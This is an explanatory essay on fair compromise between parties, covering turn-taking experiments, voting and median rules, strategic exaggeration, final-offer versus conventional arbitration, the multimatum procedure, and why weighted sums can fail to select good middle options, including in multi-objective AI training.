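*Which Way to Cooperate* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2011) had pairs of students in Israel play a fixed 80 rounds and found that cooperation collapsed at the end. In every round, each player privately drew a number and chose whether to enter or stay out. A player who entered alone earned their number, but if both entered, each earned a third of their own number. A player who stayed out earned nothing.

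When the numbers ran from 101 to 105, alternation best described what 73 per cent of players did if they saw each other's numbers after each round, and 64 per cent if they didn't. In the first group, players stayed out about 40 per cent of the time for most of the game. This fell to 23 per cent in round 79 and 5 per cent in round 80, since nobody could expect a favour in return. Two people who take turns may therefore do better if they leave the end date open or agree in advance who gets the last turn.

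### When the occasions aren't equally important

Kaplan and Ruffle also found that pairs rarely took turns when the numbers ran from 1 to 5 instead. Only 1 pair out of 31 alternated in one version of the experiment and 2 out of 31 in the other. Most players entered when they drew a high number and stayed out when they drew a low one. In the version where players saw each other's numbers afterwards, 62 per cent followed the best rule of this kind, which was to enter on a 3, 4 or 5.

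With numbers from 1 to 5, this rule earns a pair 2.88 per round on average and alternation earns 3, so the players gave up very little by using it. They also never had to stay out on a 5 because it was the other player's turn. A player gives up little by staying out on low numbers, and can start doing it without waiting for the other to join in. With numbers from 101 to 105, the best such rule earns a pair only about 77 per round, while alternation earns 103. Every round is worth nearly the same in that range, so a player loses almost nothing by ignoring the numbers.

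Kaplan and Ruffle compare this with how taxi drivers share out passengers. At a taxi rank, where every driver is equally close, they take passengers in order of arrival. When somebody phones for a taxi, the dispatcher announces the address and nearby drivers offer to go.

This suggests a way to improve on strict turns when each side cares more about some decisions than others. The couple who disagree about restaurants could let one partner choose on birthdays and the other on anniversaries, if those are the days each cares about most. One partner could also give up the choice of restaurant in return for deciding something else.

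### Trading one decision for another

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) studies groups that have several decisions to make at once. In its example, Alice wants Italian food and Bob wants Indian, but they also have to choose a film to see. Bob may accept Italian food if he can choose the film.

Suppose Alice values choosing the dinner at 8 points and choosing the film at 2, while Bob values them at 3 and 7. Neither gets any points from the other's choice. If Alice chooses the dinner and Bob the film, she gets 8 and he gets 7. Conitzer and colleagues define a person's proportional share as what they would get by deciding everything, divided by the number of people. Alice and Bob would each get 10 by choosing both, so each has a proportional share of 5, and both get well above that when they divide the choices this way.

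With more decisions, they can use a *round robin*, in which each person in turn settles any one issue that is still open. This guarantees something even to the person who goes last. Suppose there are four issues, Bob goes second, and his favourite outcomes on them are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 to him. At worst, Alice first settles the issue worth 8 to Bob, and he settles the one worth 6. She then settles the one worth 4, which leaves him the one worth 2. He therefore gets at least 6 + 2 = 8, even if everything Alice chooses is worthless to him.

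That is less than his proportional share of 10. No method can guarantee everyone a full share, because if there is only one decision and two people want opposite things, one of them will get nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore also use a weaker standard, *proportionality up to one issue*, which an outcome meets if each person could reach their share by changing a single decision in their own favour. The round robin always meets this standard. With only two equally important issues, though, the standard is very weak. Alice could decide both and the outcome would still meet it, because changing one decision would give Bob his share.

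The round robin can also miss a good compromise. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with two issues. On each, an extreme option is worth 1 to one person and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 2/3 to both. If each person chooses the extreme option on the issue where it favours them, each gets 1 in total. If they compromise on both issues, each gets 4/3. Here t is 2/3 for both people, which is too high for taking turns to beat compromising.

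Nash's rule selects the compromise in this example, because 4/3 × 4/3 is more than 1 × 1. Conitzer and colleagues prove that no other outcome is better for everyone than the one the rule selects, and that the rule always meets their standard of proportionality up to one issue. But it can leave someone with less than the round robin guarantees the person who goes last. A rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible can secure that guarantee if everyone's utilities are measured relative to it, but this rule may not meet the proportionality standard. Finding the best outcome under either rule can take impractically long when there are many people and issues. Their paper left open whether any method could meet both standards without waste.

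Later work extended the approach to decisions that can make people worse off, such as where to put a rubbish dump. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) proposes a standard for this case called general fair share. A variant of the round robin always meets this standard up to one item, and does so quickly.

Conitzer and colleagues add up each person's points across decisions, which assumes that what someone gets from one decision doesn't depend on the others. This is reasonable for a dinner and a film, but it fails for the ten strokes of the canoe, because one stroke to the left is useless unless enough others follow it. If Ana and Ben treated the strokes as ten separate issues and settled them by round robin, each would choose five, and they would hit the rock. Trading across issues works only if each issue is a plan that can succeed by itself.

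### When nobody knows what comes next

A family or a department rarely faces all its decisions at once. Martin Lackner introduced *perpetual voting* in 2020 for groups that make one decision after another. In each vote, people mark the options they approve of, and the winner depends partly on who has been disappointed in earlier votes. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) gives the example of colleagues who regularly must agree on a meeting time. Under ordinary majority rule, the same colleague could have to compromise every time.

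One simple rule of this kind gives each person a weight of 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of past decisions whose outcome they approved of. The option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins. Suppose Eva and Finn approve only of morning meetings and Gita only of afternoons, and the majority wins ties:

| Week | Weight of Eva and of Finn | Weight of Gita | Total for morning | Total for afternoon | Winner |
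| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Morning |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Morning (tie) |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | Afternoon |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Morning |

If nobody's wishes change, Gita gets her way one week in three, which matches her share of the group. A rota would do the same, but the voting rule can also adjust when wishes change. If everybody approves of a noon meeting in week 4, noon gets a total of 7/6 and wins easily, whereas a rota might have given the choice to Eva, who slightly prefers mornings.

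The rule can use only past votes, because nobody knows what the group will have to decide next. *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* (2023) examines how much fairness is possible under this restriction. It studies the limits of two families of rules that are especially easy to explain to voters, and identifies two rules with strong guarantees that groups get their way in proportion to their size.

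Approval votes don't show how much a decision matters to anyone, though. Gita's weight falls by as much when she gets the biscuits she likes as when she gets the meeting time she needs to collect her children from school. If she gets the biscuits first, she will have less say over the meeting time.

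## How parties change their claims when they expect a split

Most of the methods so far depend on people saying truthfully what they want, but people who expect a split have a reason not to. Suppose Rosa and Sam are deciding how much of a shared garden to pave, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Rosa's ideal is 0.3 and Sam's is 0.6, and each likes the result less the further it is from their ideal. They agree to each name a figure and pave the average.

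If both are honest, they pave 0.45. But Sam can get exactly what he wants by claiming 0.9, since the average of 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.6. If Rosa expects this, she claims 0, and Sam's best claim is then 1. Neither can make a more extreme claim, so they pave 0.5.

Rosa's best claim is 0.6 minus Sam's claim, and Sam's best claim is 1.2 minus Rosa's. If the result falls outside the allowed range, the best claim is the nearer end of the range. Both conditions hold only when Rosa claims 0 and Sam claims 1. Without limits on their claims, they would have no reason to stop exaggerating.

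Compared with honest averaging, the result moves only 0.05 in Sam's favour. But the claims are now almost useless as a guide to what each person wants, because two people with ideals of 0.05 and 0.95 would also claim 0 and 1.

The gain from exaggerating depends on where the ideals lie in the permitted range. If Rosa wants 0.1 and Sam wants 0.2, she claims 0, he claims 0.4, and they pave 0.2, which is his ideal. When two people know each other's ideals, the average of their best claims is always the median of the two ideals and 0.5. Whoever sets the range therefore influences the result, even if nobody wants anything near its ends.

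### The median

Suppose Tess, who wants 0.4, joins them, and the three agree to pave the median, or middle, claim. With honest claims of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, they pave 0.4. Sam gains nothing by claiming 1, because the median is still 0.4. He can change it only by claiming less than 0.4, which moves the result further from what he wants. Similarly, Rosa can change it only by claiming more than 0.4, which moves it further from what she wants. Tess already gets what she wants.

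With an odd number of people and single-peaked preferences, an honest claim is therefore best whatever the others claim. The economist Hervé Moulin studied rules of this kind in 1980. For two people, he added a fictitious voter at 0.5, as Carrasco and Fuchs (2008) explain in *Dividing and Discarding*. Rosa and Sam would then pave 0.5, as they did when they exaggerated under averaging, but their claims would be true.

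Even when everyone's claims are honest, the median can be a bad choice, because it doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. Suppose two neighbours would slightly prefer no paving, and a third uses a wheelchair and needs most of the garden paved. The median is no paving. In the 101 Club, if football and ballet are at opposite ends of a line, the median is the musical, but nearly every member would prefer a coin toss between football and ballet.

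Without single-peaked preferences, taking the median no longer ensures that people make honest claims. Suppose three people must share a pot of coffee, and they ask for hot, lukewarm and iced. The median is lukewarm. If the person who wants it hot would rather have iced than lukewarm, they do better by asking for iced, which then becomes the median.

### Halving the range

Carrasco and Fuchs propose a different procedure for two people with private ideals. A mediator asks both at the same time whether their ideal is above or below the middle of the range. If they give different answers, the middle is the result. If they give the same answer, the mediator discards the half that neither wants and asks again about the half that remains.

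If Rosa's and Sam's ideals are 0.3 and 0.6, they disagree at the first question and pave 0.5. If their ideals are 0.6 and 0.7, both first answer "above", which leaves the range from 0.5 to 1. Both ideals are below the midpoint of that range, 0.75, which leaves 0.5 to 0.75. They then disagree about the new midpoint, 0.625, so they pave 0.625.

Suppose someone with an ideal of 0.45 considers answering "above" to the first question. This lie gives a result of 0.5 if the other person's ideal is below 0.5, and a result between 0.5 and 1 if it is above. An honest answer gives 0.5 if the other person's ideal is above 0.5, and a result between 0 and 0.5, the half that contains 0.45, if it is below. When every ideal is equally likely, honesty therefore brings the result closer to 0.45 on average.

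Carrasco and Fuchs go too far in calling honesty a dominant strategy at every stage, meaning that it is best whatever the other person does. Someone at 0.45 who knew that the other was at 0.1 would do better to lie and get 0.5, because an honest answer leads to 0.25. Honesty is a dominant strategy under Moulin's median.

On average, though, halving gets closer to what people want. If each person's displeasure is the squared distance from their ideal, and both ideals are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the average totals are:

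| Rule for two people | Average total displeasure |
| --- | --- |
| Average of their true ideals | 0.083 |
| Halving the range | 0.095 |
| Median of the two ideals and 0.5 | 0.104 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.167 |

Averaging people's stated ideals cannot achieve the first figure, because people would exaggerate. Carrasco and Fuchs prove that halving is the best honest rule among those in which a higher claim never lowers the result. Their proof requires ideals to be spread evenly over the range. With other distributions, the best rule still moves in steps, but the steps are hard to calculate.

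Halving also works when the mediator can't be trusted to keep a promise. Suppose two managers report to a chief executive who cares equally about both. If they told her their exact ideals, she would be tempted to average the two whatever she had promised, so the managers would exaggerate. With halving, she learns only that one is above the middle and the other below, so the middle is her own best choice.

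The procedure works only if the middle option is safe. In the canoe example, Ana would answer "left" and Ben would answer "right", both truthfully, and the canoe would hit the rock after the first question.

### Two kinds of arbitration

When two sides can't agree, they may let an arbitrator decide. In *conventional arbitration*, each side makes an offer, and the arbitrator may impose any figure. If she takes the midpoint, we would expect both sides to exaggerate, as Rosa and Sam did. Critics add that neither side will make concessions in the earlier talks, because each concession would move the midpoint in the other side's favor. They call this the "chilling" of bargaining.

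In *final-offer arbitration*, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer as it stands. Major League Baseball uses this method for salary disputes. In 2021, Australia made it the default for disputes between digital platforms and news outlets, and the head of its competition regulator said it "stops ambit claims", meaning inflated demands.

Suppose an employer offers a pay rise of 2 per cent, and the union is deciding how much to ask for. The arbitrator will form her own view of the right figure from the facts of the case, and that figure is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 6 per cent. In final-offer arbitration, she picks the offer closer to her figure. If the union asks for 8 per cent, the midpoint between the offers is 5, so the union wins only if her figure is above 5, which has a one in four chance of happening. The average award is then 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.5 per cent.

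Bazerman and Farber (1983), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, suggest that conventional arbitrators combine the offers with the facts:

award = g × (figure based on the facts) + (1 − g) × (compromise between the offers).

The weight g rises as the offers move apart, because extreme offers seem less reasonable. In this example, g is one tenth of the gap between the offers in percentage points, and the compromise is their midpoint.

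| Union's offer | Average award if the arbitrator takes the midpoint | Average award with a rising weight on the facts | Average award with final offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 8% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| 12% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

If the arbitrator takes the midpoint, a party always gains by asking for more. If the arbitrator gives the facts more weight as demands become more extreme, the union does best by asking for 9 per cent, and going higher brings the award back towards 4. If the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer, the union does best by asking for 6 per cent. The two sides still end up 4 percentage points apart, so final offers limit exaggeration but don't bring the sides to an agreement.

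### Do arbitrators split the difference?

Bazerman and Farber studied how arbitrators decide by sending out 584 sets of 25 invented wage disputes. Fifty-nine arbitrators decided all 25. Each case gave the two sides' offers and facts such as inflation, local wages and the firm's finances. The researchers set the offers independently of the facts, so they could separate the effect of the offers on the decisions from the effect of the facts.

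Both the offers and the facts influenced the awards, and the arbitrators gave the facts more weight when the offers were further apart. So they neither simply split the difference nor ignored the offers. Only about one in ten of the people contacted sent usable answers, though, and nobody's pay depended on what they wrote.

In another set of decisions, by contrast, *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* found that arbitrators tended to split the difference, with virtually no sign that they referred systematically to the facts. But much of the variation in awards remained unexplained, so the midpoint was far from a perfect guide to any particular award.

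Records of real disputes are hard to interpret because the two sides base their offers on what they expect the arbitrator to award. If both expect her to favour a pay rise of 4 per cent, the employer may offer 2 and the union may ask for 6. An award of 4 would then look like a split even if she had never read the offers. *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* discusses this possibility, which the economist Henry Farber had raised in 1981.

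Splitting seems to be much rarer in commercial cases. CCBJ's *Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR)* reports an American Arbitration Association study of 2,547 disputes between businesses that ended in awards in 2017. Only 5.5 per cent of the awards were between 41 and 60 per cent of the amount claimed. If awards were spread evenly from nothing to the full claim, about a fifth would fall in that range.

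The association sells arbitration, and its claim that arbitrators usually rule clearly for one side is stronger than these figures support. A claimant who gets 61 per cent hasn't clearly won. The study also compared awards only with the amount claimed. If the other side admits owing 40 per cent of the claim, the midpoint between the parties is 70 per cent, so the study would count an even split as outside the middle.

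However, *Putting the Baby to Rest* (Greenbaum, 2015) also found very few compromises in a random sample of more than 400 confidential commercial awards. *Beyond Baby-Splitting*, a study of employment cases, says that the belief that arbitrators split the difference lacks empirical support but may still affect whether people choose arbitration.

The evidence for splitting comes mainly from wage disputes, where any figure is possible. Many commercial claims depend on whether somebody broke a contract, which usually has a yes-or-no answer. This may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of dispute.

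### What final offers change

New Jersey has used both methods to settle pay disputes between towns and their police and fire unions. Final-offer arbitration was the default until 1996, when conventional arbitration replaced it. In *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, Kong, Silveira and Tang used the earlier cases to estimate how the two sides chose their offers, then simulated how the later cases would have gone under final-offer arbitration.

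Kong and colleagues estimate that the expected gap between the offers was more than twice as large under conventional arbitration as under final-offer arbitration, and that final offers gave the arbitrator information more than twice as precise. Conventional awards still came closer to the ideal wage under New Jersey law. Conventional arbitrators knew less about each case, but they could choose a figure between two bad offers.

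It is less clear whether expecting a split prevents settlements. The New Jersey comparison covers only cases that arbitrators decided, so the wider gap doesn't show that fewer disputes settled. If both sides could predict the midpoint, they could agree on it and save the cost of arbitration. But whichever side conceded first would risk moving the midpoint against itself. Final-offer arbitration gives cautious parties another reason to settle, because the loser gets nothing it asked for.

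Unions won a high proportion of New Jersey's final-offer cases, although *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, by Ashenfelter and Bloom, found that the arbitrators were impartial. Estimates by Kong and colleagues suggest that the unions won so often because they disliked risk more than the employers did and therefore made more moderate offers, which arbitrators were more likely to choose. In the table above, a union that asks for 5 per cent wins 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it asks for 6.

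A high win rate is poor evidence of a strong bargaining position. Kong and colleagues estimate that the unions' caution raised the average award in arbitrated cases. But because the unions disliked risk, they would have accepted a lower guaranteed award to avoid arbitration than a risk-neutral union would.

The method of arbitration doesn't seem to change what arbitrators consider appropriate. Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, gave arbitrators 25 hypothetical cases and found no substantial difference in the standards they used for conventional and final-offer arbitration. In final-offer arbitration, they chose whichever offer was closer to the award they thought right.

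But choosing one side's offer outright can cause problems after the decision. Mas (2006) found that in the months after New Jersey police lost in final-offer arbitration, arrest rates fell and crime reports rose compared with when they won. The effects were larger when the award was further below what the police had asked for.

### When each side's t is private

The couple choosing a restaurant know each other's rankings, but not how much the other values the English restaurant (t₁ for one partner, t₂ for the other). Under the efficient rule in Börgers and Postl, with equal weights, they go to the English restaurant when t₁ + t₂ is above 1. When the sum is below 1, they go to either partner's favourite, since both give the same total utility.

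Suppose the couple ask each other for t and toss a fair coin whenever the sum is below 1. A partner with t = 0.3 prefers the toss, which is worth 0.5, and can make it more likely by claiming t = 0. If the other partner's t is 0.9, the true sum is 1.2, but the reported sum is 0.9, so they toss a coin when they should have gone to the English restaurant.

The couple could try to remove this incentive by changing the odds. Whenever they reject the English restaurant, each partner would get their favourite with probability 1 minus the other's reported t. The first partner then compares the English restaurant, worth t₁, with a 1 − t₂ chance of their favourite. The English restaurant is better for them exactly when t₁ + t₂ is above 1, which is also when the efficient rule picks it, so honesty is now best for both partners.

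If the two values of t are 0.3 and 0.2, the first partner needs an 80 per cent chance of the Italian restaurant and the second a 70 per cent chance of the Chinese. These chances add up to 150 per cent, which is impossible because the partners can go to only one restaurant. Börgers and Postl prove that any rule that kept both partners honest and always made the efficient choice would have to offer these probabilities on average, so no such rule exists. The proof assumes that each t can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and that neither partner's t gives any information about the other's.

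The problem is easier to see if one partner's utility counts for more. The efficient rule then gives the other partner either the English restaurant or their last choice, never their favourite, so that partner always claims that t is 1.

With equal weights, the best honest rule is close to the efficient one. Börgers and Postl calculated the best honest rule for 80 evenly spaced values of t, all equally likely. The main difference is that the honest rule never picks the English restaurant if either partner's t is about 0.07 or less, however much the other likes it. The loss is about 0.015 per cent of the total utility. They repeated the calculation for 100 distributions of t, and the loss was always below 0.025 per cent. With unequal weights, the loss reached about 5 per cent.

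These percentages look small partly because even a coin toss always gives a total of 1, while the efficient rule averages only about 1.17. The best honest rule still achieves about 99.9 per cent of that improvement over the toss.

The loss is larger if the partners can refuse to take part and insist on a fair toss. The best honest rule then picks the English restaurant only when t₁ + t₂ is above 1.25, and it loses 2.23 per cent of the total. That is about 16 per cent of the possible improvement over the toss.

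A couple would struggle to use the best rule over dinner. They would need a computer to work out the probabilities of the two favourites, which don't seem to follow any pattern, and they would have to know in advance how likely each value of t is.

In a simpler method, each partner privately writes down whether they prefer the English restaurant to a fair toss. They go there if both say yes, and otherwise they toss. Each partner does best by answering honestly, whatever the other writes, because an answer changes the outcome only when the other has said yes. If all values of t are equally likely, this method achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over always tossing.

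### The multimatum

Echenique and Núñez designed a procedure, the *multimatum*, that doesn't ask anyone to report their preferences. Caesar and Bibulus, the Roman consuls, could use it to choose a policy between 0 and 1:

1. Caesar proposes a set of policies.
2. Bibulus picks one of them, which settles the matter, or rejects the whole set.
3. If he rejects it, he proposes a set of his own, which must be at least as large as Caesar's.
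4. Caesar must pick a policy from that set.

Without the condition on size, Bibulus could propose a set containing only his own favourite, and Caesar would have to accept it.

Suppose Caesar wants a low policy and Bibulus wants a high one, and Caesar proposes every policy from 0 to 0.2. The best policy in that set for Bibulus is 0.2, but he can reject the set and propose every policy from 0.8 to 1, a set of the same size. Caesar then picks 0.8, the lowest policy available, so his ungenerous proposal leaves him with a much higher policy than he wanted.

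If Caesar proposes a set of length s, it must contain a policy at or above s, which Bibulus can accept. Or Bibulus can propose everything from 1 − s to 1 and get 1 − s. Either s or 1 − s is at least 1/2, so Bibulus can always get at least 1/2. Caesar's best proposal is everything from 0 to 1/2, from which Bibulus picks 1/2.

The multimatum leads to the policy that Echenique and Núñez's share-based scoring selects, which they call the compromise. This isn't always the midpoint. In one of their examples, the ideal points are 0.1 and 0.5, and the person at 0.5 dislikes each step down twice as much as an equal step up. The compromise is 0.375, while the midpoint is 0.3.

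Echenique and Núñez prove that the procedure always has this outcome if both parties look ahead and act in their own interest at every step. The senate can run it without knowing what either consul wants, but the consuls need to know each other's preferences well enough to predict the replies. The procedure therefore doesn't solve the restaurant couple's problem of private values. The proof also requires that:

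- There are two parties and a continuous range of options without gaps.
- Each party's liking changes gradually from one option to the next, and neither is indifferent among a sizeable set of options.
- At the compromise, each party would prefer some slightly different option.

Preferences don't have to be convex. In another example, one person likes the two ends of the line best and the middle least, and the other has the opposite preference. Both 1/4 and 3/4 are compromises, and each person is indifferent between them.

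The proof doesn't cover Ana and Ben in the canoe, because their compromise can break its last condition. The compromise can fall at the left edge of the rock, where no small change of course would help Ben. Moving left takes him further from his favourite side, and moving right takes him into the rock.

A couple choosing among only three restaurants has too few options to use the multimatum directly, but can use it to choose among lotteries over the restaurants, because probabilities vary continuously. If both value the English restaurant at less than 1/2, the procedure leads to a lottery between the Italian and the Chinese.

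Echenique and Núñez suggest testing the multimatum in the laboratory, since ideas about fairness may affect how people respond to the first proposal. Someone who resents a small set in the first proposal might respond differently from someone who cares only about the policy.

The parties must also agree beforehand on how to measure the size of a set. Length is a natural measure on a line, but it is hard to say which of two sets of tax laws is larger. Echenique and Núñez prove that, for any efficient policy at which neither party is fully satisfied, some way of measuring size makes that policy the compromise. If the senate already knew what Caesar and Bibulus wanted, it could decide the outcome by choosing the measure.

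## Which middles a weighted sum can and cannot select

Even if the senate got past these difficulties and knew exactly how much Caesar and Bibulus valued every policy, it would still need a rule to turn their utilities into one decision. The most common rule is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each party's utility by a weight, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. The arbiter on the Navlab vehicles combined votes this way.

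The consuls' behaviour doesn't reveal the right weights, as doubling Bibulus's utilities showed. But as long as the weights are positive and the utilities are the parties' true ones, no other option or lottery is better for everyone than the option with the highest weighted total.

To prove this, write W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) for the total, with both weights above 0, and let m be the option with the highest total.

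1. Suppose both parties prefer another option y to m. Then u₁(y) > u₁(m) and u₂(y) > u₂(m). Multiplying by the weights and adding gives W(y) > W(m), which is impossible because m has the highest total.
2. Suppose instead that both prefer a lottery L to m. The same steps, with expected utilities for L, give W(L) > W(m).
3. Expected utility is an average, so W(L) is the average of the totals of the options in L. An average can't exceed its largest member, so some option in L has a higher total than m, which is again impossible.

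The proof works for any number of parties, but every weight must be positive to guarantee that nobody loses out needlessly. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two goals, in which two actions both score 0.8 on the first goal but score 0.2 and 0.7 on the second. If the second goal has no weight, the actions tie, and the weighted sum may select the one that scores 0.2. Any positive weight on the second goal breaks the tie in favor of the action that scores 0.7.

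### One middle and two extremes

Now take a middle option worth t₁ to one side and t₂ to the other. If t₁ + t₂ is below 1, some lottery between the favourites is better for both than the middle, as the 101 Club showed. By the proof above, no positive weights can then select the middle. If t₁ + t₂ is at least 1, equal weights will do, because the middle's total is t₁ + t₂ and each favourite's total is 1. So some positive weights select the middle exactly when

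t₁ + t₂ ≥ 1.

When the sum is exactly 1, the middle only ties with the two favourites.

The table compares a good middle, worth 0.7 to one side and 0.6 to the other, with a poor one worth 0.4 to each. The two weights add up to 1.

| Weight on the first side | First side's favourite | Second side's favourite | Good middle | Poor middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
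| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The good middle has the highest total whenever the first side's weight is between about 0.36 and 0.67. The poor middle never wins, because it always totals 0.4 and one of the favourites always totals at least 0.5. When the poor middle is the only middle available, raising the first side's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 takes everything from the second side and gives it to the first. A tiny error in the weights, or in anyone's utilities, can therefore change which side gets everything.

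Changing the units of someone's utility moves these boundaries, because doubling a person's utilities has the same effect as doubling their weight. It doesn't change whether any weights select the middle.

The guarantee also covers only options that are worse for *everyone*. In the 101 Club, the musical is one member's favourite, so some weights select it. Suppose that member values football and ballet at 0, and everyone else has a weight of 1. Football and ballet then total 50 each, and the musical totals 100 × 0.1 = 10 plus the musical lover's own weight. The musical wins only if that weight is more than 40.

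### Parts of the trade-off curve that sums miss

With more options, passing the test against the two favourites isn't enough. Suppose there are three middle options:

| Option | Utility to the first side | Utility to the second side | Total with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First side's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
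| Second side's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No other single option is better than Q for both sides, and Q's two values add up to more than 1. But a coin toss between P and R is worth 0.65 to each side, more than Q gives either, so no positive weights select Q. *Decision Methods and Models*, a set of university lecture notes, calls options like Q *unsupported* and adds that the weighted-sum method finds only supported ones.

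Engineers often try many weights to map the *trade-off curve*, the set of options that no other single option beats for one side without being worse for the other. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains why this can miss parts of the curve. On a graph of the two utilities, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Finding the highest total means sliding the line outwards to the last position where it still touches an available point. The line can stop where the curve bulges outwards, but it passes over any dent. Das and Dennis therefore say that the method reaches all parts of the curve only when the curve is convex, which here means that it has no dents.

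Sometimes the dent covers nearly the whole curve. Suppose the couple who want the thermostat at 18 and 22 degrees each lose more comfort from the first degree away from their ideal than from any later degree. For example, each partner's comfort could be (d/4)², where d is the distance in degrees between the setting and the other partner's ideal. At 19 degrees, the partner who wants 18 gets (3/4)² ≈ 0.56 and the other gets (1/4)² ≈ 0.06. At 20, each gets 0.25. Any change of setting between 18 and 22 helps one partner and hurts the other, so no setting in that range is better for both than another. But with equal weights, the totals are 1 at 18 degrees, about 0.63 at 19 and 0.5 at 20, and no weights select any setting except 18 or 22.

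Qiu and colleagues recommend another rule, *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which can select options in a dent. For each option, it measures how far each side falls short of the best it could get and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. It then picks the option whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. In the table above, with equal weights, the larger shortfall is 0.5 for P and R and 0.45 for Q, so the rule selects Q.

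Whether it matters that the weighted sum doesn't select Q depends on what else the parties can do. If the law forbids them to draw lots and the decision won't come up again, Q may be the most acceptable option they have. If they can toss a coin between P and R, they lose nothing by going without Q.

### How bad middles get in anyway

Rules that look like weighted sums still put canoes on rocks. When that happens, something in the proof doesn't apply to the rule.

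Somebody may have combined the actions before evaluating them. The canoe's total is 16 at both Ana's and Ben's favourite positions, so the average of the totals is 16, but the total at the average position is −184. The proof applies to that position only if the rule evaluates it as an option, and the rule would then reject it.

Some methods for training AI systems combine things in this order. A *reward soup* is made by training a separate model for each goal and then averaging the models' parameters, the numbers that determine what each model does. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) compared this with training models on weighted sums of the goals, using summaries of Reddit posts. The reward soup scored 0.75 and the weighted sums 3.76 on *hypervolume*, which is larger when a set of models offers better and more varied trade-offs. But in a simulated task that trades the value of a treasure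 against the time taken to reach it, the soup scored higher than weighted sums with evenly spaced weights, 3.10 to 1.83, although its solutions still fell short of the trade-off curve.

Another way in is to use distance from the ideal point in place of utility. If Ana's steering has weight w and Ben's has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum of squared distances is

w(x + 2)² + (1 − w)(x − 2)²,

which is smallest at x = 2 − 4w, exactly where averaging their steering angles would put the canoe. Squared-error imitation goes wrong in the same way. The arithmetic of the weighted sum is perfectly sound here, but it applies to two imaginary people who don't mind rocks. For those people, the middle of the river has a t of 3/4, and they would be right to choose it. Ana and Ben's real t is −24.5.

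The utilities can also leave out a harm that both sides share. Suppose two offices are merging and must choose an accounting system. Each gives its own system 10 points, the other's 4, and running both systems side by side 8. Running both has the highest total, 16, against 14 for either system alone. But neither office has counted the cost of keeping two sets of records in step, because another department pays for it at first. If that eventually costs each office 5 points, running both is really worth 3 to each, and either office would be better off adopting the other's system. Its t falls from 2/3 to −1/6. (Utilities that a computer has estimated from many people's answers can be wrong for further reasons.)

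Even with the right utilities, a program may not find the option with the highest total. Many programs take small steps for as long as the total goes up. Suppose one starts at x = 0, in the middle of the rock, and weights Ana and Ben equally. A step of 0.1 to the left raises Ana's utility from −92 to −91.9 and lowers Ben's from −92 to −92.1. The total is still −184, and the same happens to the right, so the program stops on the rock. With unequal weights, it would move towards the favoured person's side and eventually leave the rock. But if the total has several peaks, a program can get stuck on a lower one whatever the weights.

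*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proves that its training method reaches a *Pareto stationary* point, where the slopes of all the goals cancel out under some set of weights. The middle of the rock is such a point, because moving left helps Ana exactly as fast as it hurts Ben. The paper correctly calls the condition necessary for Pareto optimality, but overstates it by saying that no goal can then improve unless another gets worse. On the rock, this is true of small steps, but a large step to either side gains each person about 100 points.

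Finally, the rule may not be a weighted sum at all. Some rules pick the option whose smallest utility is highest, and Nash's rule picks the one with the highest product of gains. Give both rules only sure options, and they can choose a very poor middle:

| Choice | First side | Second side | Smallest utility | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First side's favourite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second side's favourite | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
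| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both rules select the toss when the last row is included. Without that row, they select the middle, and would do so even if the middle were worth only 0.01 to each side. People who adopt these rules out of concern for the worst-off party should therefore include lotteries among the options.

### Averaging before or after applying the rule

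The last row of that table uses each side's expected utility. For a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), each side expects 0.5, so the smaller of the expected utilities is 0.5. But the smaller utility is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so its average is 0. The toss is therefore better than a middle worth 0.4 to each side if we average before taking the minimum, and much worse if we average afterward.

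Researchers in *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which trains systems by trial and error to pursue several goals, have names for the two orders. In *scalarised expected returns*, they average each goal's score over many runs and then apply the rule to the averages. In *expected scalarised returns*, they apply the rule to each run and then average the results. The two always agree for a weighted sum, because adding and averaging can be done in either order, but they can disagree for a minimum or a product.

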